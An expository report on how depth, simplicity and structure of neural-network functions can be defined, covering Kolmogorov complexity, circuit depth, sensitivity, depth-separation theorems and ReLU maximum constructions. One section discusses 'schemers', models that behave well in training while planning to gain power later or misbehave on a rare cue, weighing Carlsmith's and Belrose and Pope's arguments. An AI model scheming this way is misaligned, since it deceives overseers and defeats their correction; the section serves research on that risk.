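# How to define depth, structure and simplicity of the functions computed by neural networks

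## Functions, programs and weights: the background

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the program's overall form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses, so researchers often describe what it has learned in general terms, saying that training favours simple functions, that networks find structure in data, or that a language model reasons deeply. "Simple", "structure" and "deep" each have several exact definitions, drawn from learning theory, the theory of computation and interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally), and different definitions of the same word can give different results for the same network.

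In ordinary speech, "deep", "simple" and "structured" have little to do with one another. A deep remark goes far into its subject, a simple method is easy to follow, and a structured essay has its parts in a sensible order. The technical senses differ from these. The "deep" in deep learning refers to successive layers, and François Chollet, lead developer of the Keras software library, warned that it "isn't a reference to any kind of deeper understanding" (reprinted by Packt, a technical publisher). "Simple" no longer depends on how easily a person can understand something, so a very short program can count as simple even if it baffles anyone who looks at it, while a long table that a child could use counts as complex. "Structure" can mean either the way something is put together from parts or the amount of regularity in it.

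### What a network computes

The basic element is a unit. It takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of units that take the same inputs, and their outputs feed into the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The nonlinearity makes stacking layers worthwhile, because without it a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

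"Weights" usually includes the biases too. The architecture is everything that training leaves fixed: the number of layers, their width, and which units feed into which. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Once the weights are fixed, the network maps inputs to outputs, and this map is the function it computes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) writes the function as f_θ : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, where θ is the weights, n is the number of input values and m is the number of output values. An implementation of a function is a particular way of computing it, and one function can have many implementations.

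Many modern architectures also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its result. If a plain layer would output g(x), the same layer with a residual connection outputs x + g(x). When g(x) is close to zero, the layer barely changes its input, though it still counts as one of the network's layers.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate between attention, which lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and small networks of the kind just described, which process each position separately. Each forward pass yields one new token, which the model appends to the text before running again.

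A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out between the question and its final answer. Each token is fed back in as input, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones, and a long chain gives the model far more sequential steps than a single pass could. People can also read it, which is why Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, treat it as a valuable tool for overseeing AI models. However, it makes the phrase "the function computed" ambiguous. The phrase can mean the map from a text to the next token, which one forward pass computes, or the map from a prompt to a complete reply, which takes many passes with the same weights. A claim about how deep "the model" is may concern either map.

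### Weights, effective program, function

When people say that a network has learned a method, they often mean the computation that its trained weights carry out within the fixed architecture. This computation lies between the stored numbers and the input-output map. Zach Furman (2026) calls it the effective program in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay arguing that training amounts to a search for simple programs.

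A reader named Artemy objected in the comments that a network with its weights is already a program, in the sense that a computer can run it, and that all networks of one architecture have descriptions of the same length. Furman granted both points and replied by comparing a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a generic grid of logic components. An engineer loads a configuration that specifies a circuit, and the circuit computes a function. Every configuration has the same number of bits, but the circuits vary enormously because a configuration can leave blocks of the grid unused or fill them with redundant paths. The architecture corresponds to the grid, the weights to the configuration, and the effective program to the circuit.

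So a word such as "simple" can apply to the weights, the effective program or the function. The effective program is the hardest of these to define. The weights are a list in a file, and anyone can probe the function by feeding in inputs, but Furman concedes that how to define an effective program exactly "is not obvious at all". He still holds that the program matters more than the function for understanding training. This is disputed, and the answer depends on how training moves through the space of weights.

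### One function, two programs

Addition modulo 5 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 4, adds them, and subtracts 5 if the sum is 5 or more. It has only 25 input pairs, so it is small enough to show all three levels at once.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

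One example architecture has ten inputs, one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units and one output, which is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Five inputs stand for the possible values of the first number and five for those of the second. In each group, the input for the actual value is 1 and the others are 0. Each hidden unit has ten incoming weights, a bias and one weight to the output, so there are 300 numbers to set.

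One way to set the weights is to store the answer for each pair in its own hidden unit. The unit for 3 and 4 adds the input for "first number is 3" to the input for "second number is 4" and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Its weight to the output is the stored answer, 2. Exactly one unit is active for any pair, so the network outputs that unit's stored answer.

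The other way uses a rule and needs only three hidden units. Incoming weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 turn each group of inputs back into a number, so every one of these units can form the ordinary sum s. The first passes s on, the second computes ReLU(s − 4) and the third ReLU(s − 5). The output is

s − 5 · ReLU(s − 4) + 5 · ReLU(s − 5)

For 3 and 4, this gives 7 − 15 + 10 = 2. The last two terms are both zero when s is 4 or less and sum to −5 when s is 5 or more. The other 22 hidden units have all their weights at zero and do nothing.

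The two networks compute the same function on the 25 pairs, but they can differ on other inputs. If the inputs for 1 and 2 are both on in the first group, and the input for 4 is on in the second, the rule network treats the first number as 3 and outputs 2. In the table network, two units become active, with stored answers 0 and 1, and the output is 1. Such an input has no meaning as a sum, but the architecture accepts it. Saying that two networks compute "the same function" therefore always means that they do so on a particular set of inputs.

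Whether one of the two networks is simpler depends on whether we compare their weights, their programs or their functions. Neither is simpler by number of weights, since both have 300 in the same architecture. The table network has 95 nonzero weights and the rule network has 29, but counting only these ignores the idle parts of each network, so it already partly measures the program. The programs clearly differ, because the table network stores 25 cases while the rule network uses three units that share one sum. Both networks compute the same function on the 25 pairs, so their functions are equally simple there under any definition.

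"More structured" has the same problem. The rule network has more structure in the sense that its parts build on a common intermediate result, whereas no unit of the table network uses another unit's output. Yet the table of answers has an obvious regularity, since each row is the row above it shifted by one place, and that regularity belongs to the function, whichever network computes it. Calling one of these networks simpler or more structured therefore has no definite meaning until the level is specified. The problem also arises in trained networks. Interpretability researchers have found a trained transformer that does modular addition by trigonometry, which is a third program.

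### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Once the level is named, it still needs a measure. The most common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object in a stated language.

Suppose the language can only list a function's answers in a fixed order. Addition modulo 5 has 25 answers, each one of five values. An answer takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the whole list takes about 58 bits, as many as a random table of the same size. In Python, at eight bits a character, the expression `(a+b)%5` has seven characters and takes 56 bits, while an expression that looks the answer up in a written-out table, `"0123412340234013401240123"[5*a+b]`, has 34 characters and takes 272 bits. In Python, unlike in the listing language, a function with a simple rule can therefore have a shorter description than a random table.

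The difference between the rule's 56 bits and the table's 58 is too small to be meaningful, because the two figures come from different languages. The choice of language matters less for larger tables. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs and takes about 87,000 bits to list, while the Python rule grows to nine characters, or 72 bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in a fixed language that can express any computation (a universal language). It depends on the choice of language but not on the choice of a particular program. For a function on finitely many inputs, the object can be the list of the function's outputs. Both networks above compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity regardless of how they compute it.

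The language matters only up to a point. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in two universal languages, then for every object x

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages and not on x. The reason is that one can always write an interpreter for the second language in the first, and pay for it once. For a huge object that cost hardly counts. For 25 answers it can be many times the size of the object, so Kolmogorov complexity gives no trustworthy ranking of functions this small.

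No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Trying all programs from the shortest upwards and stopping at the first that outputs x fails because some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them beforehand. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound. One such program here is a loop that prints all 25 values of `(a+b)%5`. For a data file, the compressed version and its decompressor together provide a bound.

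Short descriptions are also rare, so calling a function simple is informative. There are 5²⁵ ways to fill in the table, roughly 3 × 10¹⁷, and fewer than 2⁴⁸ programs shorter than 48 bits. So in any given language, fewer than one table in a thousand can have a description that short.

### Circuits

Description length doesn't measure how long a computation takes. Complexity theory uses circuits for that. A circuit is a graph without loops that breaks a function down into simple operations. Its connections, called wires, carry numbers. Its nodes, called gates, each compute something from the numbers on their incoming wires once all of them have arrived. Values enter on the input wires, and the answer appears at the output gates. The circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the time the computation would take if every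 gate acted as soon as its inputs arrived.

All of this depends on which gates we allow. If a gate could compute any function, a single gate could compute addition modulo 5 or anything else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow operations on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or maximum, and piecewise smooth functions of one number, such as the ReLU. A network's long sums must then be split into trees of pairwise additions, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

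If we count only those rounds and leave out zero weights, the table network needs six rounds, one to add the two inputs of each hidden unit and five to add up the stored answers. The rule network needs five rounds, three to form s from eight inputs and two to combine its three units. Both networks have one hidden layer, but the table network has the longer chain of additions even though it only looks up answers.

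These are depths of two particular circuits. The circuit depth of a function is the smallest depth that any allowed circuit for it can have, so the two networks again share a single value, and finding it would mean searching through circuits that resemble neither network. Interpretability researchers instead use "circuit" to mean a subset of a trained network's components and connections that they claim carries out some behaviour. This report calls such a subset a "network circuit". The three working units in the rule network, together with their connections, would be an example.

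## Why claims about simple or deep models need definitions

The claim that training favours simple functions can be true by one accepted measure of simplicity and false by another if the two measures rank the same functions in opposite orders. An experiment that supports the claim by one measure is then no evidence for it by the other. This is the main argument for defining words like "simple" before using them in claims about models, and it holds only if the measures do disagree.

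### Parity and a random table

A function that reads ten bits and outputs one can be written as a table of 1,024 zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the 2¹⁰ possible inputs. Parity outputs 1 when the number of ones among the ten bits is odd and 0 when it is even. Tossing a fair coin for each input produces another table to compare with parity's.

Parity has a very short description. If the ten input bits are in a list x, the Python expression `sum(x)%2` computes it in eight characters, or 64 bits. Counting short programs as in the previous section shows that, in any given language, fewer than one table in a thousand has a program shorter than 1,014 bits. The shortest program for a random table is therefore almost always about as long as the table written out in full.

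Sensitivity ranks parity and the random table in the opposite order. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that, when flipped individually, change the output. Flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so parity has sensitivity 10 at every input, the highest possible value. In the random table, the entries for inputs that differ in one bit come from separate coin tosses and differ half the time, so the expected sensitivity is 10 × ½ = 5. A random table's average sensitivity over all 1,024 inputs is rarely more than 0.2 away from 5.

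Both results are correct. Description length measures how briefly someone can state the rule, and sensitivity measures how often the output jumps when the input changes slightly. Other measures give different results again. The entropy of the outputs, for example, depends only on the share of inputs with output 1. It is highest, at one bit, when that share is half, which is true of parity and very nearly true of a random table.

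A function's depth depends on which gates the circuit may use. With gates that take two bits each, the parity of ten bits needs depth four. Fewer than 2⁹⁶⁷ functions have such circuits of depth seven or less, so almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten bits need depth at least eight. If AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs and negation is free, depth two is enough for any function, with one AND gate for each input string on which the function equals 1 and one OR gate to combine their outputs.

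| Measure | Parity | Random table | Simpler or shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 64 bits in Python | about 1,024 bits | parity |
| Average sensitivity | 10 | about 5 | random table |
| Entropy of the outputs | 1 bit | almost 1 bit | no real difference |
| Circuit depth, two-input gates | 4 | 8 or more, nearly always | parity |
| Circuit depth, AND and OR gates of any size | 2 | 2 | no difference |

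Measures of simplicity also disagree about trained networks. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, after further training on a large photograph collection. These included their own "effective degree", which measures how much the output bends along straight lines between data points, and sharpness, which measures how fast the error rises when the weights change slightly. Among models trained on blended pairs of images, those that were simpler by effective degree tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, while those that were simpler by sharpness tended to have a larger one.

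Parity also shows why evidence about one measure of simplicity may not apply to another. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that compress well. Parity over a hidden subset of the input bits has a short program, but it has long been a standard hard case for gradient-based training, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes. The 2023 result therefore doesn't imply that networks easily learn any function with a short program. A guess that gets the subset wrong by a single bit agrees with the true function on exactly half the inputs, which is no better than chance, so a method that learns from averages over examples gets no sign that it is close. Furman points out that parities are easy for an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights at once. The difficulty therefore lies in how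 stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, searches.

### Changing the language

The 64-bit figure for parity is specific to Python, and another language could give a different one. The usual reason for not worrying about this is the invariance theorem, the bound |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c from the previous section. If y is more complex than x by over 2c bits in one language, it is also more complex in the other, because switching languages raises x's complexity by at most c and lowers y's by at most c. With a smaller gap, the order can flip.

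Whether parity is simpler than a random table T depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. For example, we can define a language in which a program that starts with 0 prints T and stops, while a program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its bits as Python. This language is universal, because it can run any Python program with one extra bit at the front. In this language, T has complexity 1 and parity is more complex than T.

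The theorem allows this language, although nobody would choose it, since it hides the table in the interpreter. The constant between it and Python is about 1,000 bits, roughly the size of the objects being compared. For 30-bit inputs, a random table has over a billion entries but the constant is still about 1,000 bits, so hiding T no longer makes any difference.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, raises this problem in "Simplicity arguments for scheming", a section of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter to a given analysis. He suspects that some discussions implicitly rely on "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property which all the measures track imperfectly. He thinks this view has some merit, because his impression is that different measures often agree, but he declines to assume it.

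### Calling "simple" whatever training prefers

One way to avoid choosing a language is to define the simple functions as those that appear most often when a network's weights are drawn at random. A function with probability P then has a code of −log₂ P bits, so one that appears an eighth of the time has a code of 3 bits, and one that appears one time in a million has a code of about 20. By this definition, networks are biased towards simple functions, but every other random process is also biased towards simple outputs, whatever it produces. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, is substantive only if simplicity means something other than likelihood.

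The same suspicion hangs over a theoretical result that researchers often cite for simplicity bias, the Levin bound. It limits the probability P(f) that random weights implement a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c doesn't depend on f. The constant c has to include the length of a description of the map from weights to functions, so the bound has content when that description is short. Carlsmith therefore goes slightly too far in worrying that the bound is close to vacuous because anyone who knows a distribution, whatever it is, can give its likely functions short codes. But the bound isn't specific to neural networks, and it only implies that complex functions must be rare, so simple functions could be rare too.

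We should measure simplicity independently, then check which functions networks favour. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) contrasts arguments from algorithmic information theory, which presuppose a bias, with its own derivation, which proves one, though only for a single unit with no constant term. Claims that use an independent measure can also turn out false. *Sometimes less is more* mentions networks with specialised activation functions that favour complex functions, which would be impossible if "simple" meant "what the network favours".

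*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) applies the circularity objection to the claim that networks generalise because generalising solutions fill a large volume of weight space. It argues that, as a basic explanation, this claim is either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a solution generalises depends on the data used to test it. The paper prefers to explain generalisation by simplicity bias, which it describes as well defined through the probabilities that a learning setup gives to functions. Those probabilities alone would give only trivial simplicity, but the paper avoids the objection because it also cites evidence linking them to a separate measure, description length.

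### Does simplicity favour hidden goals?

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Some researchers argue that a bias towards simplicity makes schemers more likely. A model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as following instructions honestly. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on whichever of these goals is simplest.

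Carlsmith separates two senses of "simple". Re-writing simplicity, which he takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is how short the code is when someone rewrites the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity is how few weights the network uses for the algorithm. He often works with parameter simplicity because weights are limited, and a network that uses fewer for one task has more left for other tasks that increase reward.

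Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose that 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each takes at most a million parameters, so leaving honesty out would save at most a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave it out, because it has to understand what its trainers want. It can save only on the parameters that specify which stored concept is its goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a label needs only 50 bits on average, and at one parameter per bit that is one twenty-billionth of the model. The schemer may also need extra parameters for its strategic reasoning. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals but that the advantage may be very small. If simplicity is measured by description length, a change of language could also easily reverse a 50-bit gap.

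Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the argument altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They object that "simplicity" is highly ambiguous, and that if it means a short description in an efficient language, it is just another word for likelihood. They also parody the argument. A network that overfits, getting the training examples right and new ones wrong, can compute something as simple as a constant outside the training set. By the same reasoning, simplicity should favour overfitting, which is not what happens. However, such a network must store the training answers and switch to the constant everywhere else, which usually takes a longer description than one rule for all inputs.

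Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of training make scheming unlikely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, but scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. They estimate the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

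These arguments also depend on definitions. The point about shallowness concerns a single forward pass, and a model that writes out a chain of thought uses many. The point about frequency depends on how one averages. Consider the ten-bit function that outputs 1 only when all ten bits are 1, a toy version of a model that misbehaves on one rare cue. Its sensitivity is 10 at that input, 1 at each of the ten neighbouring inputs and 0 everywhere else, so the average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02. This makes it one of the simplest functions by average sensitivity, even though its maximum sensitivity is the same as parity's. A bias against functions that change a lot on average would therefore hardly affect a schemer that waits for a rare cue.

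The essay mainly criticises a related counting argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because more goals are compatible with scheming than with good behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning fails for a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Nearly all functions that fit those problems get the remaining sums wrong, yet trained networks generalise. This comparison counts functions, but training adjusts weights. In the rule network for addition modulo 5, each of the 22 idle units has 11 numbers that can take any value as long as the unit's output weight stays at zero. A count of functions leaves out these 242 numbers, which can vary without changing the function.

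A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent if one counts specifications. A goal that takes up 3 bits of a 10-bit program leaves 7 bits free, so 128 programs share it, while only 4 programs share a goal that takes up 8 bits. The commenter adds that program length and running time can give different answers about which model is simpler. A schemer might have a short program, but deception takes more computation than honesty because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

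*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle: what is the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle. "A random AI goal" is just as unclear until someone describes the process that produces it. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The poster replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet selection can make legs common.

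The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further the counted space is from real training. The simplicity argument deserves similar treatment. It gives schemers a tiny advantage if simplicity is measured by parameter count and a disadvantage if it is measured by running time, and nobody in this exchange measures which of the two SGD responds to when it shapes a model's goals.

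### What a definition has to fix

Most of these disagreements come from leaving one of five things open.

1. The object. It can be the weights, the effective program or the function.
2. The language or the allowed operations. Parity's depth falls from four to two when gates can take any number of inputs.
3. The inputs and the tolerance. If nine of the ten bits are always 0, parity just copies the remaining bit. If a description can get one answer in ten wrong, the cost of a random table falls from about 1,024 bits to roughly 550.
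4. Whether to take the minimum over all implementations. As Furman puts it, calling a function simple in Kolmogorov's sense means that a short program for it exists somewhere among all programs. Gradient descent has only the implementation in front of it and the nearby weights, so two networks with identical outputs can train differently.
5. How one obtains the value. For Kolmogorov complexity, researchers use compressors and other stand-ins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) warns that these will wrongly rate pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, as highly complex, although a short program prints them.

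Two definitions can both settle all five and still be very different. Zhang and colleagues fit a polynomial to the network's output along each line between two data points, then multiply the size of each coefficient by its degree and add up the results. For example, a coefficient of 2 on degree 1 and one of 0.5 on degree 8 give 2 + 4 = 6. Scherlis (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimates how likely a random draw of weights is to land near a trained network and behave almost identically. In one example, "almost identically" means that the two sets of output probabilities differ by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

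| | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective degree | Local KL volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | list of a function's outputs | function along lines between data points | region of weights around a trained network |
| Language or yardstick | a universal programming language | polynomials up to a set degree | a Gaussian or uniform distribution over weights |
| Match required | exact, on all listed inputs | best polynomial fit | KL divergence below a set limit |
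| Minimum over all implementations | yes | no | no |
| How one gets the value | upper bounds only | average over sampled lines | estimate by sampling |

Local KL volume is a probability, so calling a network simple because its volume is large would bring back the circularity objection. Scherlis avoids this by stating exactly which event has that probability.

### The case for starting without a definition

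Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand definitions first. Furman tells readers of his program-synthesis essay that they can follow most of it with a rough, know-it-when-you-see-it idea of "program", and he regards a formal definition as a goal of the research. Past work gives him some support. Researchers worked out how a transformer uses trigonometry to do modular addition without an agreed definition of the program inside a network, and a rough idea was enough for them to know what to look for. Carlsmith likewise favours parameter simplicity while admitting that the idea is hazy and leaving open exactly how to measure it.

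A definition chosen early can also be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues want a measure of simplicity that applies across tasks and architectures, is practical for large trained models, and can be used as a training objective. They find that existing measures usually meet only some of these conditions. Several also change when the function stays the same. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the size of the weights but not the function the network computes. Zhang and colleagues chose their own formula partly by testing different ways of weighting the coefficients and keeping the one that worked best. That is a reasonable way to find a useful measure, but a formula chosen for its performance in such tests is weaker evidence that simplicity itself explains generalisation.

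Using words like "simple" and "deep" loosely is harmless when the next step is to examine a network's internals, because the findings will be more specific than the words that prompted the search. But someone who forecasts that simplicity makes schemers likely, or unlikely, is asking others to act on the claim before there is a schemer to examine, and they can't judge it without knowing which measure of simplicity it uses.

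## Depth as the fewest sequential steps a function needs

Circuit depth measures how many sequential steps a function needs. As a formula, the definition from the background section is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Work done in parallel does not add to this depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their measure of opaque serial depth on this definition. They chose it partly because they then don't have to decide whether a normalisation step, for example, counts as a layer. Charles Bennett's logical depth is a different quantity, which measures how long an object's short descriptions take to run.

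A function's depth depends on which gates the circuit may use, as parity showed, and also on how many. The depth-two circuit for the parity of ten bits needs 512 AND gates. For 100 bits it needs 2⁹⁹, about 6 × 10²⁹, whereas a tree of 99 two-input gates computes the same parity in seven rounds. The depth-two circuit is a lookup table, and every function has one, so without a limit on circuit size no function is deep. Even if each gate is limited to two inputs, an exponentially large table gives any function of n inputs a depth of about n, however many steps the obvious computation takes. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth needs exponentially many gates to compute parity.

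Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. This limit is clear for a family of ever larger networks but not for a single network, because any number of gates is below some polynomial. A strict definition for a single network would have to specify a maximum number of gates.

Finding the minimum is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count two steps for the first layer, four for the second and three for the output, so the depth is at most nine. A lower bound is much harder to get, because proving one requires showing that no shallower circuit computes the function.

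### Telgarsky's sawtooth

The best-known lower bound for neural networks comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. It starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. On that interval, two ReLU units compute it:

T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces a second as x goes from ½ to 1 and T(x) falls back to 0. Each further application of T doubles the number of tents, so ten applications give 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces. The network that computes this function has ten hidden layers of two units each.

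A single hidden layer needs far more units to make the same number of pieces. With one real input, a ReLU unit bends at one point, and a weighted sum of m units can bend only where one of them does, so it has at most m + 1 pieces. The sawtooth's 1,024 pieces therefore require at least 1,023 units in one layer. A lemma in Telgarsky's earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows more generally that adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while composing them can give k × l.

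The sawtooth's depth is less than ten, however. One layer of four units can trace two tents, so five such layers compute the same function, still with 20 units in total. Wider layers reduce the number of layers further.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The number of hidden layers the sawtooth needs depends on how many units the network is allowed. It needs two layers with at most 64 units, but only one with at most 1,024.

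A shallow network can't get close to the sawtooth either. The output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces and crosses the height ½ at most 101 times, while the sawtooth crosses it 1,024 times. By Telgarsky's counting argument, the network's output is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 40% of the stretches between the sawtooth's crossings. His main theorem extends this to any number of layers. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and about 3k³ units, but that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. The theorem also covers shallow networks whose gates take maxima or compute piecewise polynomials, with a size limit that tightens as the gates become more complicated, so the limitation isn't specific to the ReLU. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*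 (2026) gives a version that compares networks of roughly L² layers with networks of L layers.

Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that a single extra layer can help, which neither version shows. They found an exponential gap between two and three layers for functions of many inputs. Their functions are also less extreme, because their steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The sawtooth's slope doubles with every tent map added and reaches 1,024 when the sawtooth has 1,024 pieces.

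### Representing and learning

All these theorems show that weights with a certain behaviour exist in one kind of network and not in another, but they don't show that training will find them. Suppose a network being trained on the sawtooth has learned to compose nine tent maps and lacks only the tenth. Over evenly spread inputs, the correlation between its output and the target is exactly zero, so, as with parity, averages over the inputs give no indication of how close the network is. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that training on a version of Telgarsky's function fails even in networks deep enough to represent it. The function is a good example of depth because shallow networks do hardly better than guessing on it, and this same property goes along with its being hard to learn.

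Separation theorems also do not show how many functions benefit from depth. Telgarsky proved that if there are enough data points relative to the number of weights and layers, then for nearly all labellings of those points, a network of fixed design gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong, whatever its weights. Depth therefore adds only a small set of functions, and whether these include useful tasks is an empirical question.

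Some separations do cover learning. Most of these compare networks of two or three layers, but *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a class of "deep quadratic functions" that networks of constant depth and polynomial width can't approximate, and proves that an efficient procedure learns them using networks of logarithmic depth. This is stronger evidence that depth helps in training, though still only for functions constructed to show a separation.

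### How many layers does a maximum need?

Counting layers becomes delicate when the output has to be exactly right. The maximum of two numbers takes one hidden layer, because

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and a layer can pass x₁ through as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). A knockout tournament then finds the maximum of n numbers in log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, which is two for four numbers and three for five. The maximum matters because of a theorem by Wang and Sun from 2005. Any continuous function of d inputs made of finitely many linear pieces, which means any function a ReLU network can compute, is a sum and difference of maxima of d + 1 linear expressions. Enough layers for that maximum are therefore enough for every such function.

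Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, conjectured that nothing beats the tournament. With two-input gates this would be easy to prove, since an output can depend on at most 2ᵏ inputs after k rounds. But a ReLU unit can add and subtract any number of values before it applies its one nonlinear step, and the conjecture turned out to be false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers:

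max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄)

Each of the nine terms takes maxima of pairs in the first hidden layer and compares sums of them in the second. For example,

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) )

When x₁ is the largest number, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. For the inputs 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2, the added terms are 10, 7, 9, 8 and 7 and the subtracted terms are 9, 8, 7 and 7, so the result is ½ (41 − 31) = 5. Bakaev and colleagues reused the construction to compute the maximum of n numbers in ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

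Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, extended this much further by computer search. They fixed a family of two-layer building blocks, each the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and looked for a weighted sum of blocks that equals the maximum. Since the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, they could average each block over all orderings and then check only sorted inputs. Sorting fixes which input each pairwise maximum equals, and the search reduces to a system of linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. They found that two hidden layers are enough for up to 12 numbers, and that ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for n numbers in general. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for up to eight numbers, solving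 a system of 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns for the eight-number case.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

The best known lower bound is still two hidden layers. The maximum of three numbers needs two, and no function has been proven to need more if width is unlimited. Rueß and colleagues now conjecture that two hidden layers are always enough, the opposite of the original claim. Their search kept succeeding until the systems grew too large to solve, which is suggestive but covers only small n.

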